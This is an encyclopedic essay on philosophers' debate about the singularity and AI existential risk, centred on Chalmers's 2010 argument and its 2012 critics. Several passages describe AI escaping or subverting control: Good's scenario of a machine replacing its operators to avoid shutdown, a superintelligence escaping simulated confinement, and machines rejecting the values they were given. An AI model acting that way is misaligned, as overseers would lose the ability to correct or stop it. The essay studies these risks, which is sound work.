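# Academic philosophers on the technological singularity and existential risk from AI

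## The idea of a singularity and its neglect by philosophers before 2010

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than people and then rapidly pull far ahead by designing their own successors. Mathematicians and computer scientists proposed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, and science-fiction writers and futurists popularized it. Academic philosophers mostly came to it late. Much of their debate starts from a long 2010 article by David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, who asked whether such an event is likely and what it would mean for us. A related question is whether such machines could bring humanity to an end. Some philosophers take the danger seriously, some think the argument for it fails at one step or another, and some think it draws attention away from worse or nearer problems.

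### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War and helped to run some of the earliest electronic computers. He developed the idea of an intelligence explosion over several years. In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and then one with the baby Newton's for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected science to advance "explosively" from that point, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

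The essay contains some of the doubts that philosophers raised half a century later. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, since a brain with too many neurons could have insoluble problems of organisation, but he thought such a ceiling unlikely. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

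The most widely quoted version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

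This argument skips a small step, because a machine that is better at design than its makers is not obviously able to design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010) supplies this step in *The Singularity*. People built the first machine, so it is at most as good as the best machine people can build. It can build a better machine than people can, so it can build one better than itself. Similar reasoning applies to its successor.

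Even with the step filled in, the argument shows only that each machine would be more intelligent than the last, provided that every machine does what it can. It does not show how far the improvement would go. Suppose the first machine improves on human intelligence by 10 per cent, the next adds 5 percentage points, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds 20 per cent. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink this quickly, and much of the later dispute is about whether to expect them.

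Good is often remembered as an optimist, which is partly fair. His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." But his famous sentence about the last invention ends with a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people almost always leave this condition out, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote for a computing award in 1998. By then Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

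### Three things called "the singularity"

Good never used the word "singularity", but the mathematician John von Neumann did, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Von Neumann said that technological progress seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The modern use comes from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote about the idea in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, past which nobody can see. He was thinking partly of science fiction, since he believed that writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar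 future. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction preserves the text of the piece in its entry for *Singularity*.

Ten years later, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He described four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise: a computer might "wake up", a large network and its users might "wake up" together, people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, only faster. He himself considered the creation of something smarter than humans essential, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches. He also thought that Good had described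 the runaway correctly but shied away from its consequences, since such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a much larger audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His theme was accelerating change, and he forecast human-level artificial intelligence by 2030, based on estimates of when engineers could emulate a whole human brain. He also extended his projections past the singularity and described life after it, which is inconsistent with Vinge's view that what follows is unknowable.

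By 2010, "the singularity" could mean quite different things, and Chalmers distinguished three senses. In a loose sense, it means any technological change that speeds up until its consequences become unpredictable. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. In a very strict sense, closer to the mathematical one, speed and intelligence both go to infinity within a finite time.

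The strict sense sounds absurd, but there is an argument behind it, and the arithmetic is simple. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out a version in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, gave a shorter one in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research work, and machines of human level take over the research. The first doubling takes them two calendar years. They now think twice as fast, so two years of work fits into one calendar year, then into six months, then three. The times add up as

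2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level by the same date. Physics presumably forbids this, as he says, though he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He calls the process a "speed explosion" and keeps it apart from the intelligence explosion, because either could happen without the other. Chalmers uses "singularity" only in the core sense, and most of the philosophers who answered him were answering a claim about that.

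### Superintelligence, existential risk, alignment

The explosion is supposed to end in superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford, defines this as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific work, wisdom and social skills. He deliberately leaves open what such an intellect would be made of and whether it would be conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects and one cannot have a conversation with them. Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, for AI at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse.

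Bostrom also supplied the other term that the debate depends on, "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer), and treats probability as a third dimension. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it came to pass, it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

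This definition covers more than extinction, because humanity would also suffer an existential disaster if it survived forever in a stunted condition. It excludes terrible events from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom says that a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be endurable for humanity as a whole for this reason. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the threshold needlessly high and demotes catastrophes that cause suffering on a planetary scale.

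Bostrom counts something as a risk if there is some subjective probability of disaster given what people know at the time, even if the disaster later proves to have been impossible. His example is the worry that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. By this standard, people can call superintelligence an existential risk without showing that it is possible, as long as they cannot rule it out. The argument is then about how much probability to assign it.

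Bostrom ranked sudden ways for intelligent life to end, very roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. It does this without malice, because its makers gave it a goal that leaves out nearly everything they care about.

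Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the task of avoiding such mistakes by making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, want. The concern predates the term. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that lukeprog (2012) compiled for the web forum LessWrong, quotes Good as saying in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good warned against counting on being able to switch off a dangerous machine, since it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machines' motives as they watch those of politicians.

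### Who was discussing it

Chalmers reports that despite these publications, philosophers, cognitive scientists and artificial intelligence researchers mostly took no interest in the idea. Good was an eminent academic, but few appreciated his article when it appeared. Awret (2012), who edited a journal issue on Chalmers's article, wrote in *Introduction* that the subject had until recently been less popular with philosophers than with mathematicians, futurists and AI researchers. Neither Chalmers nor Awret counted articles, and Awret's statement is weaker corroboration than it looks because Awret goes on to quote Chalmers's own paragraph on the neglect.

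Chalmers lists his exceptions in a footnote. Of the four people he names, only Bostrom (1998 and 2003) worked as a philosopher. The others are the economist Robin Hanson (2008), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2005) and the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998). The footnote also mentions Bostrom's research institute at Oxford. Hofstadter also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, though he doubted forecasts that such machines were only decades away.

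Bostrom's papers also don't look much like the philosophy of their time. The 1998 paper is mostly an engineering estimate. Bostrom multiplies the number of neurons in the brain by the synapses per neuron, their firing rate and the information in each signal, and gets about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Moravec's earlier method, based on the human retina, gives 10<sup>14</sup>. Bostrom then extends the trend in computer speed and finds that the fastest machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The paper first appeared in a journal of futures studies, and a philosophy journal reprinted it only in 2006. In his 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he calls superintelligence the most important invention anyone will ever make. That paper came out in a volume from an institute for systems research and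 cybernetics.

Most discussion of the singularity took place outside academia. Chalmers names internet forums, popular media and books, and workshops held by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded and that was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One such forum was the Extropians email list, which began in 1991 and drew people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. Over two weeks in September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's singularity there, including whether people could understand posthuman minds at all. Vinge and Yudkowsky both took part. Bostrom had posted his definition of superintelligence to the same list a month earlier. He told readers of the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that his paper on existential risks grew out of a talk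 at a gathering of the institute, which was devoted to nanotechnology. The few academics who took up the subject and the amateurs were therefore to some extent the same people. Chalmers too began working on it in earnest after he was invited to speak at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009.

### What philosophers were debating instead

Philosophers wrote a great deal about artificial intelligence in these decades, but their question was whether a machine could think or understand. In 1950, in the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing had proposed counting a machine as thinking if it could answer questions over a teleprinter as a person would. The best-known replies were negative. J. R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine could match the human mind, Hubert Dreyfus denied that computation could reproduce human thought, and John Searle and Ned Block argued that even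 a perfect imitation might have no mind. Turing also said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, but this prediction did not start a comparable literature.

Vinge noticed the imbalance in 1993, writing that most of the controversy was about whether a machine could equal a human being. He thought that if one could, something more intelligent would follow shortly. The two questions do overlap. If Lucas was right, there may never be a machine capable of starting an intelligence explosion. Searle's objection is less of an obstacle, because Good's argument depends on machines designing better machines, which they might do without understanding anything.

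Chalmers suggests that so few philosophers took up Good's question because the idea's highly speculative flavour may have put academics off. Bostrom had asked in 2002 why there was so little systematic work on existential risks in general. He too mentioned that the subject was speculative, and added that it cuts across disciplines, that many of the gravest risks come from technologies people had only begun to understand, and that the subject is depressing to think about. Both men wanted the subject to get more attention, and neither offered evidence for these guesses. Good's forecasts probably did not help. He had given a date of 1978 for an ultraintelligent machine and had thought one more likely than not by the end of the century, but both dates passed without one.

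## Chalmers's argument that the singularity deserves serious study

In his 2010 article, Chalmers tries to put the existing argument for the singularity into a form that philosophers and scientists can examine. He sets out numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false and what follows from denying it. He does not promise conclusive arguments. He also argues on practical grounds that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion is worth thinking about, because one might cure every known disease or end the human race. In a 2012 reply to commentators, he is more specific, writing that if the chance of a singularity in the next century is even 1 per cent, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.

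A reader could accept that practical point while doubting every premise of the formal argument, whose much stronger conclusion is that superintelligence will exist within a few centuries unless something stops people or machines from building it.

### The three premises

The argument starts from human-level AI, by which Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. It then climbs to AI+ and from there to AI++, or superintelligence. He names a premise for each step:

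1. Equivalence: people will build human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines the argument's vague time phrases. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all three steps combined, which is still roughly within centuries. Many singularity enthusiasts expected the whole process to take only decades, and Chalmers thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the last two steps. The looser limits make the premises easier to defend, but they also make the conclusion hard to test, because the deadline falls after the lifetimes of everyone who read the article in 2010.

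A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters are therefore either situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, or motivational, such as a loss of interest or a legal ban. He keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would be that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it, which is close to trivial. If people turn out not to be clever enough to design human-level AI, the equivalence premise is false, but this does not count as a defeater.

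### Why expect human-level AI

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that such an emulation would be human-level AI. He concludes that there will be human-level AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.

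The argument's weak point is its time limit. Chalmers argues that one can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and so can simulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. This supports the claim that emulation is possible in principle, but not any claim about when it will happen. In 2012 Chalmers offered a rough schedule, giving researchers the rest of this century to simulate individual cells and the connections between them, a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and he was a little sceptical of a technical report in which Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg suggested that emulation was decades away.

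Chalmers responds briefly to philosophers who deny that a computer could match a human mind. His argument doesn't require the machine to be a computer in the ordinary sense. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers might then build a machine that uses the same processes. Others object that an emulation would have no real understanding. He replies that he is measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, and that a machine with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it has an inner life. He takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical steers the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers is a dualist about consciousness, meaning he thinks it involves something beyond the physical facts. He still sees little evidence that anything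 nonphysical steers the brain in this way, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

His other argument for the equivalence premise appeals to evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic might say that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers responds by rewording the claim to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that the critic has to deny this openly.

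Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman pressed a better form of the objection in 2012. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, only creatures on planets where it did can ask about it, so our own existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers thought this worry could be partly answered, but together with doubts about the complexity of evolution, it persuaded him to make the evolutionary argument secondary and rest the equivalence premise mainly on emulation. He added that one sound argument is enough. That is true of the equivalence premise, but relying on emulation makes the extension premise harder to defend, because emulation is the method of building human-level AI that leads least directly to anything better.

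### When Chalmers expected it

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but his credence that it would arrive before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". He was struck by the field's history of optimistic predictions and disappointments, and quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis's remark that a year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God. He also thought the main bottleneck was software, and that forecasts based on hardware trends were a poor guide because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

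Chalmers gives no new figure in his 2012 reply. He concedes that the gap between existing systems and human-level AI may count against forecasts of years, and perhaps of decades, but not against his own forecast of centuries.

AI had changed a good deal by the time Chalmers discussed the subject on the journalist Chris Hayes's podcast, in *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?* (Hayes and Chalmers 2026). Chalmers said that chatbots sometimes do better than people in five-minute versions of Turing's test. He thought an expert judge with two hours would still detect the machine, so AI systems were not yet indistinguishable from people, "but they're getting there". He also described how neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, revived around 2012. Their basic design was similar to what researchers had used for some time, and the big difference was computing power.

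That history casts some doubt on Chalmers's reason for discounting hardware trends in 2010. It doesn't refute him, because a 2012 image classifier was far below human level and further progress may have needed new ideas. But if computing power mattered more than he supposed, one of his reasons for expecting a long wait was weaker than it looked, though the three decades in his forecast have not yet passed.

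### From human-level AI to AI+

Chalmers supports the extension premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and the result will be AI+. He says the only real question is whether the method that produces human-level AI will be extendible.

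Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can improve it to produce greater intelligence, but not every method is extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more faithful copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Computer programs are different, because programmers can improve almost all of them. He expects the same of learning algorithms and of artificial evolution, in which a population of programs varies and the better ones survive. If emulation comes first, he thinks it will help people find an extendible method. They could run emulated researchers on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works.

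Contrary to what Chalmers says, the rest of this argument doesn't quite follow from the definition of an extendible method. His human-level AI need only match an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one. Improving the method therefore has to take AI from average human intelligence to beyond the highest, and a method could be easy to improve without getting that far. It would be odd if progress stalled within that range, so this flaw in the argument is probably not serious.

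An opponent could also suggest that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that they are at a local peak, where any small change would make them less intelligent. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to reach an upper limit only recently. Even if people are at a local peak, designers aren't limited to small changes. They can sometimes see a promising design that is quite different and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

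Improving human brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants is another route to AI+. Chalmers counts a brain with implants as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would qualify. He suspects this could only be a first stage, because living tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise formalizes Good's argument. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI<sub>1</sub> and its creator AI<sub>0</sub>, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series can create the next one, enough steps will lead to superintelligence.

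Chalmers's argument depends mainly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. More precisely, a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could build. Without this assumption, the gains in intelligence from one generation of machines to the next could shrink towards nothing. The thesis would fail if there were a ceiling on intelligence, or if more intelligent systems were not reliably better designers.

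Chalmers has some evidence for the thesis, though it is thin. He says that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. In his example, the gap between Turing and an average person is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows at most that somewhat better designers can make much better things. The thesis is about designers making better designers, and Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

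Chalmers reports that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley challenged the same point with a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers says that it is unclear whether we can train a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The human brain's capacity may also limit improvement. Designing machines may well be different in these respects, but this needs an argument, because the parody has the same form as the original. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed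 that none of his commentators had focused on it.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of machine that people can build and that can go on building its own kind, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. The process could even begin below human level, with a system that was poor at most things but good at improving itself, although he regards humans as the clearest example of a starting point.

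The argument also faces a technical difficulty about measurement. Suppose that successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some scale of intelligence. If we replace each score x with 1 − 1/x, the same machines score 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, and their scores seem to approach a limit of 1. Chalmers accepts that for any scale on which his argument works, there will almost certainly be another on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. One way to do this is to treat δ as a ratio and define superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times.

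### What speed adds

So far the argument includes no premise about how long each generation takes. Chalmers justifies "soon after" by adding that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than ours. The speed explosion, in which endless doublings occur within four years, is the extreme case.

The timing depends heavily on whether speed also increases. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations, because 1.1<sup>49</sup> is a little over 100. At two calendar years per generation, that is 98 years, which is too long to count as "within decades". If speed doubles with each generation, all 49 take just under four years.

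This result holds even if the doubling eventually stops. If speed levelled off after ten doublings, at about a thousand times its starting value, the first ten generations would still take just under four years, and the remaining 39 would take about four weeks in total. A more serious worry is that some of the work may not speed up at all. If every generation also needed six calendar months to build and test hardware, that would add more than 24 years. The process would still meet Chalmers's generous deadline, but it would look much less like an explosion.

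### Doing without general intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that it can be compared across humans and machines. Chalmers thinks his argument doesn't require either assumption. It needs only two capacities, which he calls G and H. G must amplify itself, meaning that we can build systems with more G than we have, and that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to build systems with G. His example is programming ability. H must be a capacity we care about that rises when G rises far enough. If both conditions hold, G will explode and H will explode with it, unless something prevents this.

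This version is more cautious than it may seem, because it raises the question of which capacities would increase together. Chalmers's examples of capacities we might care about include the ability to do science, to make weapons, to take over the world and to be happy. A machine might become an excellent programmer and remain very bad at politics. Different abilities tend to go together in people, but this is weak evidence that they would in machines. He notes that a capacity need not increase in the designers. An excellent designer might be no happier than its predecessors and still be able to create happier systems, if it chose to. He suspects that enough abilities would increase together to make any explosion an interesting one, but he calls the extent of this an open question. Anyone who argues from an intelligence explosion to human extinction must answer that question, since a machine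 that excelled only at programming would be a different kind of threat from one that excelled at war.

### What might stop it

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is a lack of motivation. People might decide that a singularity would be bad and ban the research, though he doubts a ban could last indefinitely. The machines might also be unwilling to create successors, either because we designed them that way or because they realised that doing so was not in their interests. Chalmers grants that a single AI+ system with a strong desire to create something greater would be enough to overcome this obstacle if it came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems may be able to keep it under control.

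Chalmers discussed preventing the development of AI+ with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to stop it, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This one discussion led him to remark that an arms race might follow once governments understood the stakes.

Chalmers formally concludes that superintelligence will exist, absent defeaters. He puts no probability on the singularity itself, and his closing judgement is that a singularity is "certainly not out of the question". This judgement is weaker than his formal conclusion partly because of the defeaters, whose likelihood he does not try to estimate, and partly because he has doubts about the proportionality thesis.

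### The danger of wrong values

Chalmers leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, but he distinguishes what would be good for us from what would be good from a neutral standpoint. The two can conflict. If machines replaced humanity altogether, it would presumably be bad for us, but someone who thinks a life's value depends on its intelligence and complexity could still call it an improvement.

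Chalmers argues that what happens in a world with superintelligence may depend largely on what the superintelligence values. A machine could be disastrous without being hostile. If it values scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence, we can't expect humans to survive in the long run. Even a machine that values human life, but only as one form of conscious life among others, might not preserve us.

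It therefore makes sense to build good values into the first systems and hope that they pass those values on. Emulated humans would begin with values much like ours, which are imperfect in ways we at least understand. For other kinds of AI, Chalmers suggests that the system should care about human well-being, obey human commands, and value much of what we value. Each approach has its own risk. A machine that wants human values to be fulfilled might change our values into ones that are easier to fulfil, and one that values the same things as we do might compete with us for them.

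How programmers can shape a system's goals also depends on how they build it. If they write the system by hand, they can perhaps write its goals by hand. If they train it, they can only reward the behaviour they like, and if they evolve it, they can only select for that behaviour. Chalmers is especially uneasy about evolving systems, because creatures that evolved to maximise their own reproduction are unlikely to defer to another species. The neural networks that Hayes and Chalmers discussed in 2026 acquire their abilities by learning, so their makers have to shape the networks' goals indirectly.

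Good values could also be lost from one generation of AI to the next. In an emergency, a well-meaning machine might have to create a powerful successor without time to get its values right. Yudkowsky and others hoped for AI with values that would provably stay benign through every generation. Chalmers considers this an ideal worth aiming for, but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI+ to come about that way. He suggests slowing the process by giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He also recommends confining early systems to simulated worlds, though he thinks a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He admits that commercial or military competition may lead people to ignore all these precautions.

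All this advice assumes that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have whatever values its makers gave it. Chalmers traces this assumption to David Hume, who held that reason does not dictate what one should ultimately want. On this view, even a fully rational system could have any values. Immanuel Kant held instead that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

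If Kant was right that rationality correlates with morality, and if intelligence correlates with rationality, a superintelligent machine might reject the values we gave it because it saw that they were irrational. This would make it harder to control but might also make it morally better. Chalmers says that in that case an intelligence explosion could lead to a "morality explosion", and that we could presumably expect the resulting machines to be benign.

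Chalmers lists several ways in which the Kantian hope that a highly intelligent machine would also be moral could fail. A machine might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant's notion of rationality might already include morality, so that a machine could be clever without being rational in his sense. A further problem follows from a point earlier in the article. If there is a case that replacing humanity would be good from a neutral standpoint, a perfectly moral machine might accept it, so the machine's morality would not guarantee our safety. Chalmers sympathizes more with Hume but is not certain, and he remarks that an old dispute about the rationality of values may turn out to have enormous practical consequences.

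### A place for humans afterwards

Chalmers sees four possible futures for humans in a world with AI+: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration with them. He prefers integration, which in the long run would probably mean uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. He thinks an upload would be conscious. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with exact functional substitutes, he argues, it would be strange for consciousness to vanish at a single replacement or to fade away without the person noticing. He is less sure that the upload would be the same person, and considers gradual replacement the safest method. A 2009 survey asked 931 philosophers about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. Of these, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that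 the traveller survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies. For people who die before uploading is possible, Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct them from brain scans, recordings and writings.

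## How the commentators of 2012 answered Chalmers

At a party after the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Chalmers and Awret agreed that the singularity would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which published Chalmers's article. They invited some commentaries, other people submitted theirs, and the 26 that appeared in 2012 filled two issues. Chalmers replied to all of them together. The publisher later combined the two issues in a book, *The Singularity* (2016).

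Chalmers numbered his premises so that critics would say which step they rejected, and he judged that this had only partly worked. He counted seven outright sceptical commentaries, of which three examined his arguments in detail and four expressed doubts without really engaging with them. He is not a neutral judge of this, and Awret's summaries of the same articles include some objections that Chalmers doesn't answer.

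### Whether anyone could emulate a brain

Chalmers's first premise, that people will build human-level AI within centuries, relies mainly on brain emulation. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers*, denies both that the brain is a machine in the sense Chalmers needs and that people will be able to emulate it. One of her reasons is that neurons are not fixed components but keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers answers that engineers can simulate the adaptation too, along with the chemistry behind it, and that this extra detail makes the task harder but not different in kind. How persuasive this is depends on how much of the chemistry matters to intelligence, since the need for more and more detail could delay emulation beyond the centuries the premise allows.

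Greenfield also considers consciousness essential to understanding and wisdom. Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, says that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasizes culture. All three suspect that intelligence involves more than processing information. Chalmers replies that he never said otherwise. He says that readers who equate intelligence with understanding can substitute "understanding" in each premise without affecting the argument. If bodies and culture matter, he adds, engineers can give the AI a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain, which would need more computing power.

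Chalmers recommended keeping early AI systems in simulated worlds for safety. Awret reports that Heylighen expects this to greatly reduce their abilities, because he thinks nobody can successfully simulate senses that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If he is right, a confined system may be safe partly because it is less intelligent, and researchers could learn little from it about how the same design would behave outside the simulation.

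Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, disputes the claim that one can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. He suggests that making an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers doesn't need an exact copy, because brains already contain background noise, and a simulation that stays within the range of that noise would produce behavior the person might have produced anyway. This seems a good answer, though it leaves open how long it would take to build such a simulation.

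The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tries to refute Chalmers with the theory of computation, which classifies systems by what they can compute. Ordinary computers belong to one class, and mathematicians can describe a higher class of systems that would compute things no ordinary computer can. Bringsjord argues that a system in the ordinary class can never create one in the higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. He also argues that people belong to the higher class, so AI can't even match us.

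Chalmers replies that intelligence doesn't depend on these classes. If people belong to the ordinary class, then so do mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it. If people belong to the higher class, Chalmers answers much as he did to Penrose, that engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes. The first reply is enough to defeat Bringsjord's main argument, because a machine could be far more intelligent than any person without computing anything that a laptop with enough time and memory couldn't.

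### What evolution shows

Shulman and Bostrom objected to the evolutionary argument on the grounds that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. This helped persuade Chalmers to make the argument secondary. But they also looked for ways around the objection, and Awret describes their article as an attempt to salvage the argument.

One way is the "self-indication assumption", which says that your existence favors hypotheses with more observers. Suppose that on one hypothesis intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, and on another, one in a billion. The first hypothesis implies a million times as many planets with intelligent life, so if each has a similar population, your existence favors it by a million to one. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this assumption, although a million to one seems like a lot of evidence to get from merely existing.

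Parallel evolution provides more ordinary evidence. Octopuses developed some intelligence separately from our own ancestors. Intelligence had to evolve once on Earth for us to ask how likely it is, but it didn't have to evolve twice, so the second case is evidence about that likelihood. Octopuses are far less intelligent than humans, though, so this is only weak evidence about the later steps to human-level intelligence. According to Awret's summary, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on a planet like ours.

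Plotnitsky worries instead that hundreds of millions of years of evolution may involve too much complexity for anyone to reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers need only a process that, like evolution, produces intelligence, and that it could take quite a different route. He admits he has no knockdown argument that this is feasible within centuries.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

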